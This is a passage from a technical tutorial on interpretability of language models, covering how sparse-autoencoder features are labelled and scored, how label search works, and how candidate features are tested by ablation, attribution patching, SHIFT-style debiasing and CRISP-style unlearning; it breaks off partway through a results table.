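You can search a dictionary's feature labels with just a phrase, without the labelled examples of the concept that a contrastive search needs. A feature label is a short natural-language description attached to a feature. Many public dictionaries come with labels written by a language model, so you can type "apology" and read the matches. Labels can also come from the tags in a dataset, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's Stack Exchange work. Most labels summarise the text that activates a feature, so they describe what the feature detects but not how it would affect the output.

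### How a feature gets its label

The method goes back to May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly. One likely reason is that most neurons don't represent a single concept.

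SAE features have proved easier to describe. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that their labels scored significantly higher than labels for neurons. Their open-source pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, choose 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each.
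3. Show these to an "explainer" model (Llama 3.1 70B), with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and ask for a short description.
4. Give the description to a "scorer" model and measure how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text.

One feature was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. This description is reasonable, but a keyword search for "retreat" would not find the feature.

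Labelling a million features this way cost about $200. The short examples suit most features, but Paulo and colleagues expected the pipeline to give poor descriptions of features that depend on longer stretches of text. The pipeline also can't describe features that are too rare to activate in the sample. These made up an average of 15% of the features per layer in the 131,000-feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B.

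### Scoring a label

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation, in which a model reads the description and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues instead treated a description as a yes-or-no classifier, since a feature is inactive on nearly all text and a good description should predict when it is active.

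In **detection**, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. In **fuzzing**, it reads passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. Suppose a feature is active on "the" in legal documents, but its label is just "the word 'the'". The scorer would do well at fuzzing, because correct marks would always be on "the", but badly at detection, because almost every passage contains the word.

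Two other scores don't require a model to make a judgement. The embedding score uses vectors of the label and the passages to measure whether activating passages are more similar to the label than other passages are. The surprisal score measures whether the label makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores for 81 labels with human ratings of how well each label described a feature's activations in particular passages:

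| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $50 |

Researchers still use small versions of these tests. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 neurons and classified 20 new passages for each, 10 on which the neuron was active and 10 on which it was silent. The average score over 100 neurons is fairly precise, but 20 passages are too few to score any one neuron precisely. If a label's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the label could easily score 70% or 90%. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a similar score to study whether interpretable features also steer well, which is covered in "How well each selection method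 predicts control".

As with F1 in the previous section, a test with equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature makes the label look more accurate than it is. Paulo and colleagues say a typical feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, if a label matches 90% of activating passages and 10% of the others, fewer than one in 1,000 of the passages it matches would activate the feature.

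### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A language model that is shown only a feature's strongest activations can write a label that is too narrow, because those examples may be more like each other than like the rest. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also weakly active on other bridges. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples were concise and good at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but increasingly inaccurate on weaker activations. Sampling examples from all ten deciles of activation strength gave better average scores, though some of the resulting labels were too broad to mean much.

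Top examples can also produce labels that are too broad. If a feature's strongest activations are all on apologies from airlines, "apologies" and "apologies from airlines" both fit. To rule out the broader label, the explainer would need examples of other apologies on which the feature does not activate.

Testing a feature's label on the examples that activate it most strongly can hide these errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mix of top-activating and random examples, although SAE features still outperformed the alternatives.

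Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both kinds of error. They took 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that each label covers, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. To find labels that were too narrow, they collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it. If *E* is the set of test phrases that the label covers and *A* is the set that activates the neuron, then:

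$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Even for these top-scoring labels, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron did not activate on about a third of the text its label covered, and half of the text that activated the neuron fell outside the label. (Precision and recall are swapped relative to the previous section, where the activation predicted the concept, because here the label predicts the activation.) For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it was active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

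Huang and colleagues explain how such labels can get high simulation scores. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five top examples and five random ones. If "2001" appears in 0.1% of passages, there is only about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) that any of the five random examples contains it, so the test would almost never expose the error.

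Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's output. They ran prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" while setting selected neurons to the values they had on "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring labels for the relevant concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons that were more active on relevant words than on other words had a much larger effect. Choosing neurons by this difference in activity is a simple contrastive search, so the result favours examples over labels when the two disagree. The experiment covered only neurons, so SAE features may behave differently.

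Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta.

### What a high label score can hide

A feature's score also depends on which examples the pipeline happens to draw. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly labelled and scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Average scores hardly changed, but the scores of individual features did. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

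$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

They treat 0.75 as good. When they redrew the examples, the figure for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. The ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was much less sensitive to the choice of explainer model, with values of 0.75 and 0.85. Fuzzing, which best matched human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' test, changed a lot when only the wording of the label changed (0.24 and 0.27).

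A low intraclass correlation can occur when the labels are wrong, but also when most features are about equally easy to describe, which leaves few stable differences to measure. In either case, ranking search results by label score is not much use, and a candidate with a score of 0.7 may be as good as one with 0.8.

Labels can score well even when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the models and labelled the features. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing results for random and trained weights overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

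The control suggests an explanation. Even in a random network, the word "sorry" starts from the same vector each time it occurs. An SAE can learn a feature for that word, and "the word 'sorry'" will be an accurate label. Heap and colleagues measured how concentrated a feature's activity is on particular tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

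$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "sorry" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as you would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Random models tended to have lower entropy that didn't increase in later layers.

Heap and colleagues discuss two of the earlier experiments that found clearer differences between trained and random models. One used a transformer with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, so size may explain the disagreement. The other used chess games. Useful concepts in language are often rare and tied to particular tokens, but this may not be true in chess. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average label scores are not evidence that SAEs learn something from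 trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, but randomised part of the SAE. Labels for these partly random dictionaries scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in one version the dictionary could still learn a lot. Training could move each decoder direction until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

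When searching for a concept, the main risk is choosing a well-labelled feature that detects only one word. The label may not reveal this, but you can find out quickly by checking which tokens activate the feature or by computing its entropy.

### Labels for what a feature promotes

Some features have a clear effect on the output even though the text that activates them shows no clear pattern. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its input-based label had a detection score of only 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Someone searching input-based labels for a feature to steer the model towards reputation could easily miss this one.

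Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced an intervention score. The explainer describes how the output changes when someone amplifies the feature. The score then measures how much more probable that description, *z*, becomes to a scorer model after it reads steered text instead of ordinary text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

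A very strong intervention can make any feature easy to describe, because the model may repeat one word endlessly. So intervention scores are comparable only between interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. The intervention score distinguished a trained SAE from a randomly initialised one. However, Paulo and colleagues did not run Heap and colleagues' test with a random language model.

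Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two cheaper ways to write labels from a feature's effects. The first, VocabProj, uses the matrix *W*ᵤ that the language model applies to its final activation vector to give every token in its vocabulary a score. Applying the same matrix to a feature's decoder direction **d** shows which tokens the feature directly promotes:

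$$\mathbf{s} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

For simplicity, this example omits LayerNorm, the model's usual rescaling step. Suppose *W*ᵤ has the row (0, 2) for "ocean", (1, 1) for "boat" and (2, −1) for "bark". The toy "sea" feature, with direction (0, 1), then gives them scores of 2, 1 and −1, so it promotes "ocean" most and suppresses "bark". An explainer model reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes the feature's label.

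VocabProj doesn't account for how later layers change the direction, which may be why its labels matched the output less well in early layers. The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers by clamping the feature to a high value on 32 short random prompts, running the rest of the model, and averaging the change in each token's score. The explainer then describes the tokens that changed most.

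Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The label passed if average activation was higher on the first set. A label that was too broad could still pass, because the second set was unrelated to it. For the output test, they amplified or suppressed the feature at four strengths while the model being studied continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same for two random features. A judge model then tried to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, which it could do a third of the time by guessing.

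These are the pass rates, in percent, for two groups of dictionaries. The first group is trained on the output of each layer's MLP (the part that processes each token separately), and the second on the residual stream.

| Evidence given to the explainer | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input | Output | GPT-2 small, residual stream: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
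| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| Top examples and VocabProj | 62.1 | 45.8 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| Top examples and TokenChange | 65.8 | 48.9 | 58.8 | 47.2 |

Labels written from activating text did far better on the input test. Output-based labels did better on the output test, but by a smaller and less consistent margin. The margin was clearer for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where labels from top examples passed 49.2% of the time, VocabProj labels 56.5% and TokenChange labels 54.9%. If the judge guesses whenever it can't recognise the effect, it recognised about 24%, 35% and 32% of the features, so most labels of either kind did not identify what the feature did to the text.

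Combining the evidence helped, and the best combinations for Gemma beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Giving all the raw evidence to the explainer worked best for predicting inputs. Writing the labels separately and joining them worked best for predicting outputs, which suggests that a search index should store both labels for each feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23% the two had to be combined. One feature, for example, was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

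Output-based labels can also describe features for which nobody has found activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built test inputs from the tokens that the output methods had identified. These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Many of the successful inputs were artificial, with just one token after the start-of-text marker, so some of these features may still matter little in normal use.

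Both methods can describe only what tokens can express, so they work badly for some features, such as those that track position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not separate concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so anyone using these labels should check the sign before steering.

### Requiring the input and output descriptions to pass

A combined label can blur the difference between what a feature detects and what it promotes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent called DAFI that writes a separate description of each, then a third, "functional" description of how they are connected. For example, if a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the functional description would be that mentions of cats lead to affectionate words.

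DAFI tests each description and requires all three to pass:

- **Input:** The feature must be active on at least 80% of test prompts that the description covers, and inactive on at least 80% of prompts that are close in meaning but outside it. The second group are hard negatives, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test lacked.
- **Output:** DAFI amplifies the feature in text that already activates it and records the change Δ in each token's score. The description gains credit for promoted tokens that it covers and loses credit for suppressed tokens that it covers. The result must be at least 0.5.
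- **Functional:** A judge model rates the evidence for the connection from 1 to 5, and the rating must be at least 4.

The output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{covered, promoted}} \Delta \;-\; \sum_{\text{covered, suppressed}} |\Delta|}{\sum_{\text{promoted}} \Delta}$$

Suppose amplifying a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "gadget" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2.5. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it scores (3 + 2)/6 = 0.83 and passes. "Words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (3 + 2 − 2.5)/6 = 0.42 and fails.

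When a description fails, the agent looks at the errors, collects more evidence and revises it, for up to ten rounds. It can also test every token in the vocabulary in a short template. One feature was not active on any token alone, but it was active on 39 tokens when they came after the word "Despite", including "flawless" and "reassurance".

Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 features from Gemma 2 2B. The share that passed all three tests rose from 8% for the first descriptions to 80% after revision. Some of this improvement probably comes from revising descriptions until they pass the same kind of test that is then used to evaluate them. The result also depends on the passing threshold. If the functional description needs a rating of 5 instead of 4, only 16.4% of features pass.

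DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the descriptions and also judged them. A second model agreed with 87% of its output decisions and 80% of its functional decisions. Two members of the team rated 40 features without seeing the scores. One agreed with 95% of the functional decisions, and the other with 92.5%.

On 100 of the features, DAFI's average output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. But DAFI used about 760,000 language-model tokens per feature, over 150 times as many as TokenChange, so it makes more sense to run DAFI on a shortlist of candidates than on a whole dictionary.

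For 215 features, both the input and output descriptions passed. Only 29.3% of these features promoted the same concept that activated them. Another 63.7% promoted a different but related concept. A feature active on "tourism" promoted destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, and one active on currencies promoted the names of countries. The remaining 7% had no supported connection between the two concepts. One of these features was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", so amplifying it to make a model write about progress might produce British English instead.

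Liu and colleagues also tested whether these descriptions help select features for steering. They used 500 concepts from AXBENCH, each already paired with a feature from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and had a judge model decide from DAFI's results which features were likely to steer well. They then plotted the average steering score as they kept fewer pairs. The area under the curve was 23.2% larger with DAFI's selection than with no filtering, and 30.5% larger than with filtering by the output score of Arad and colleagues, which measures how far amplifying a feature raises the probability of the words its decoder direction points to. However, the average score without filtering was only 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 2, so even a 23% improvement leaves most of these features steering poorly.

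### Searching the labels

A keyword search returns labels that contain the query. An embedding search converts the query and every label to vectors and returns the labels with the highest cosine similarity to the query, so "apology" can match "expressions of regret". Bills and colleagues embedded their neuron descriptions to group them (quoted in Willison, 2023). Neuronpedia offers search over its labels, and Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) connected their steering toolkit, EasySteer, to Neuronpedia so users can retrieve features directly.

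Searching with several wordings helps, because the explainer's labels for the same pattern may differ between layers. For apologising, you might try "sorry", "regret", "admitting fault" and "replies to customer complaints". Most labels describe inputs, so you might also search for situations that lead to an apology, such as complaints and late deliveries. A feature active in those situations may promote the apology itself.

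An embedding search always returns something, even if the dictionary has no suitable feature, so the top result may be a poor match. An empty keyword search doesn't rule out a suitable feature, because the feature's label may use other words or miss the concept, or the feature may have no label.

For each promising result, it helps to check how the label was made, since some labels on Neuronpedia come from activating examples alone, while others also use the tokens that the feature promotes. It also helps to read examples at several activation strengths. If the strongest examples of an "apologies" feature are apologies but the weaker ones are condolences and polite refusals, the feature probably responds to something broader. You can also write ten sentences of your own, five with apologies and five hard negatives such as "the roof was in a sorry state", and see which ones activate the feature.

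Candidates that remain after this step can go into the contrastive ranking from the previous section, which also scores features with bad or missing labels. If a feature labelled "polite language" ranks first on well-matched apology examples and one labelled "apologies" ranks five hundredth, the "polite language" feature is the better one to test by intervention.

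## Testing candidates by removing them

Ablation tests whether the model needs a candidate feature to produce the concept. You remove the feature while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

### Running an ablation

An ablation has five steps:

1. Choose texts on which the feature is active, and a number *m* that measures the behaviour.
2. Run the model normally and record *m*.
3. Run it again, replacing the feature's activation at every token with zero or with its average over some set of texts.
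4. Add back the original reconstruction error, so that this feature is the only thing you changed.
5. Subtract the first value of *m* from the second, and average the differences over the texts.

Suppose you want to know whether a feature makes a model apologise. You give the model the start of a reply to a customer, "Your parcel arrived broken, and we are very", and define *m* as log P("sorry") − log P("pleased"). Comparing two words filters out some irrelevant changes. If the ablation only made "truly" more likely as the next word, the other two probabilities would shrink by the same factor and *m* would not move. With invented numbers:

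| Run | Activation | P("sorry") | P("pleased") | *m* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.5 | |
| Set to mean | 3 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.1 | −1.4 |

The two ablations differ here because the mean comes from other replies to complaints, where the feature is usually active. Mean ablation removes only what distinguishes this reply from the others, while zero ablation removes the feature's whole contribution. If you took the mean over ordinary web text, where the feature is nearly always inactive, it would be close to zero and the two results would be almost the same. Zero ablation is usually more relevant when you want to suppress a concept. Mean ablation is safer for a feature that is active on almost everything, because the later layers may never have received a vector without it.

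With matched pairs of texts, you can instead set the feature to the activation it has on the other text in the pair. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

### Estimating every feature's effect at once

Each active feature needs its own run, so testing one email can take thousands of runs. Marks and colleagues used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together.

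Setting feature *i* to zero changes the activation vector by −*f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ. For a small change in the vector, calculus gives the approximate change in *m* as the gradient of *m* times the change:

$$m(\mathbf{x}') - m(\mathbf{x}) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot (\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x}) = -f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\left(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\right)$$

Replacing the activation with a value *c* instead of zero changes the term −*f*ᵢ to (*c* − *f*ᵢ). The gradient is the same for every feature, so the whole dictionary needs only one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, followed by multiplication.

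In the toy dictionary example from the first section, **x** = (5, 4). Suppose the gradient of *m* at that point is (0.2, 0.5). The dog feature has activation 1.5 and direction (1, 0), so the estimated effect of removing it is −1.5 × 0.2 = −0.3. The French feature has activation 4 and direction (0.6, 0.8), so its estimate is −4 × (0.12 + 0.40) = −2.08. The sea feature is inactive, so its estimate is zero.

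The shortcut fails when the effect levels off. Suppose *m* = 1 − e^(−*a*) and the feature's activation *a* is 5. Zeroing the feature lowers *m* from 0.993 to 0, a change of −0.993. But the curve is almost flat at *a* = 5, with a slope of 0.0067, so the shortcut predicts a change of only −5 × 0.0067 = −0.034. It would rank this feature far too low.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the old activation and the new one:

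$$\text{effect} \approx (c - a)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m'\!\left(c + \tfrac{k}{N}(a-c)\right)$$

Marks and colleagues used *N* = 10, which in this example gives the points 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4.5. The average slope is 0.252 and the estimate is −1.26. That is still 27% too large, because the points include the steep start of the curve and leave out its flat end, but the feature would no longer drop out of the ranking. With 100 points the estimate is −1.02.

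Marks and colleagues found that the plain gradient was accurate for most SAE features in their two models. It underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate. Both methods are approximations, so it makes sense to use them to make a shortlist of features and then ablate each one. Ablation also lets you use measures that have no gradient, such as the share of 100 generated replies that contain an apology.

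Ranking features by estimated effect (attribution) can select different features from ranking them by correlation. Shan and Mueller (2025) compared the two rankings for reducing demographic bias in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating the features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. For bias about education, the features chosen by correlation worked better, so it seems safer to try both.

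### Sparse Feature Circuits and SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find circuits, which are sets of features and error terms, at particular tokens, that together drive a behaviour. One of their tests was subject–verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They kept the circuit *C* and set everything else to its mean. Writing *M* for the full model and ∅ for a model with everything set to its mean, they scored the circuit by the share of performance it preserved:

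$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

About 100 nodes preserved most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. Preserving half the performance with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. This comparison favours the features, because some of the nodes are error vectors with many dimensions, and performance dropped severely without the residual stream's error vectors. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features respond to specific words that differ between the training and test sentences.

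The reverse test is more informative for someone who wants to suppress a behaviour. Ablating a few of the circuit's features destroyed the models' ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error terms left in place. Getting the same effect by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

Their second experiment, SHIFT, is closer to a practical search. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender. They then:

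1. Found the features with the largest estimated effects on the classifier, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. Looked at each feature's top examples and promoted words on Neuronpedia, and judged 55 and 43 of them irrelevant to profession.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. Retrained the classifier on the same biased data, with the features still removed.

The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should match a person's gender 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

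| | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Judged features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

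Removing the same number of random features did almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. Marks and colleagues also tried removing the features that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, which requires labels the human judges didn't have. This gave the same profession accuracy in Pythia (88.5%) and somewhat higher accuracy in Gemma (80.8%), so the judges chose features nearly as well as the method that used the labels.

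Gender was an easy concept to target, though. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reanalysis on the Alignment Forum, found that removing only the 10 features right after the embedding layer, before the model has combined any words, raised Pythia's profession accuracy to 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, without using an SAE, gave 93.7% when the classifier read layer 1. The experiment therefore shows that people can find and remove features for gendered words, but it gives little evidence about concepts that no word list captures, such as flattery. The reanalysis makes the same objection to the dataset and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

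### Automating the test

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing dictionaries, includes two automatic tests adapted from SHIFT. Both use linear probes, which are classifiers applied directly to the activation vector.

**Spurious correlation removal** starts with a probe trained on biased data, as in SHIFT. A second probe, trained to predict the unwanted label, replaces the human judge. The test ablates the *n* features that contribute most to this second probe and measures how much of the lost accuracy the first probe regains:

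$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here *A*(oracle) is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted label. For the SHIFT results before retraining, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies that the test never retrains the biased probe after the ablation, so scores don't include the extra accuracy that SHIFT gained from retraining.

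**Targeted probe perturbation** needs no biased data. It trains one probe per class, such as accountant, architect and dentist, and ablates the top features for one class at a time. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the other classes. If ablating the accountant features lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' by 3, the accountant class contributes a difference of 22 points to the average.

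Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation over steering because it is a stricter test of whether the selected features cover the whole concept. They ablated between 5 and 500 features and focused on 20 because a person could inspect that many.

The probes read the same vector that the SAE rebuilds, so no later layer is involved. The tests measure whether information about a concept is gone from that vector, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will stop writing about the concept.

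The scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on one fixed dictionary with different random seeds. With 50 features ablated, targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as dictionaries were trained longer. Chanin concluded that neither test should be used to evaluate SAEs. That conclusion is about ranking dictionaries. Comparing the damage to a target with the damage to its neighbours is still a sensible way to test candidates, provided you repeat it with several seeds.

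### When removing a feature changes nothing

Finding no effect when you remove a feature is weak evidence that it is unimportant. The simplest explanation is that another feature duplicates its effect. Suppose two features contribute to the earlier levelling-off curve, so that *m* = 1 − e^(−(*a*₁ + *a*₂)), and both activations are 2.5. Removing either feature changes *m* by only −0.075, but removing both changes it by −0.993. Someone who tested them one at a time would probably discard both.

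Later layers can also compensate for the ablation. In the reply about the broken parcel, they can still attend to "arrived broken" at the earlier tokens and produce the apology. You can check for this by running a second SAE on a later layer during the ablation. If the apology features there are as active as they were without the ablation, the model has recovered the concept in another way.

An ablation that has no effect in a late layer is worth repeating in an earlier one, because it may have come too late to change the output. Karvonen and colleagues describe a spelling task in which the model moves information about a word to the final token of the prompt, after which ablating features at the word itself has no effect. They also tested removing hazardous biology knowledge by clamping features to negative values. At the latest layers they tried, layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma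 2 9B, this scored near zero for every dictionary size.

Removing a candidate feature may also have no effect because the model produces the output by default. In *Micro-experiment*, an informal forum comment on gender in Gemma 2 2B, steering female-related features with a multiplier of −0.1 was enough to switch the output from "woman" to "man", but steering male-related features with a multiplier of −1 did not produce a female noun. The comment suggests that the model treats people as male unless something indicates otherwise. If so, there may be no "male" feature whose removal would change the answer, although the model clearly represents gender.

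### Removing groups, and telling removal from damage

Ablating a group of candidates together solves the problem of duplicates but doesn't show which members matter. Suppose the group contains the two duplicates above and a third feature that does nothing. Removing all three changes *m* by −0.993. Restoring either duplicate on its own then brings *m* back to 0.918, while restoring only the third leaves it at zero.

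Restoring features one at a time fails in the opposite case, where the output needs two features at once. If an apology requires both "something went wrong" and "we are responsible", restoring either alone achieves nothing, and both look irrelevant. Removing either one from the intact model would reveal its role. It therefore helps to run both tests on a short list of candidates. A long list has too many combinations to test them all, and features that interact in more complicated ways can still be missed.

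Removing a bigger group of features also does more damage to the rest of the model's behaviour. Suppose removing 50 features stops a model apologising, but its average loss on news articles (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) rises from 2.5 to 3.4. The model has become worse at writing in general, and the apologies may have stopped for that reason. If the loss had risen only to 2.52, the result would be much stronger evidence that the features are tied to apologising.

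Tests on unrelated text won't reveal damage to concepts close to the target. If the target is apologies, you would also want to check thanks, condolences and polite refusals. SHIFT caused this kind of damage in Gemma, where removing 43 features eliminated nearly all of a classifier's dependence on gender but left its accuracy on profession at 76%. Retraining the classifier raised that to 95%, so the information about profession was still there, but the classifier couldn't use it well without retraining, which a language model doesn't get when you steer it while it runs.

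### Training a concept out of the weights

Anyone who has a copy of an open model can simply leave the ablation out. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, therefore used features to guide a permanent change to the weights. CRISP compares a target set, such as abstracts on expert-level virology, with a retain set of general biology. For each feature it computes two scores, where φ counts the tokens on which the feature is active and *A* adds up its activations:

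$$\Delta\phi_i = \phi_i^{\text{target}} - \phi_i^{\text{retain}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{A_i^{\text{target}}}{A_i^{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

It takes the *k* features with the largest count difference and keeps those whose ratio ρ reaches a threshold. It then fine-tunes the model with a small set of added weights, balancing three goals:

- Low activation of the selected features on target texts.
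- Activation vectors on the retain set that stay close to the original model's.
- Final-layer vectors that stay close to the original on 20 ordinary sentences about the subject, so that the model can still write fluently about it.

Because the first goal applies only to target texts, a selected feature can stay active elsewhere.

Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with two methods that alter whole activation vectors, RMU and ELM, trying 200 settings for each. These are the results for hazardous biology, with accuracies as percentages. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on the hazardous questions.

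| Model | Method | Hazardous questions | General biology | MMLU | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| | ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
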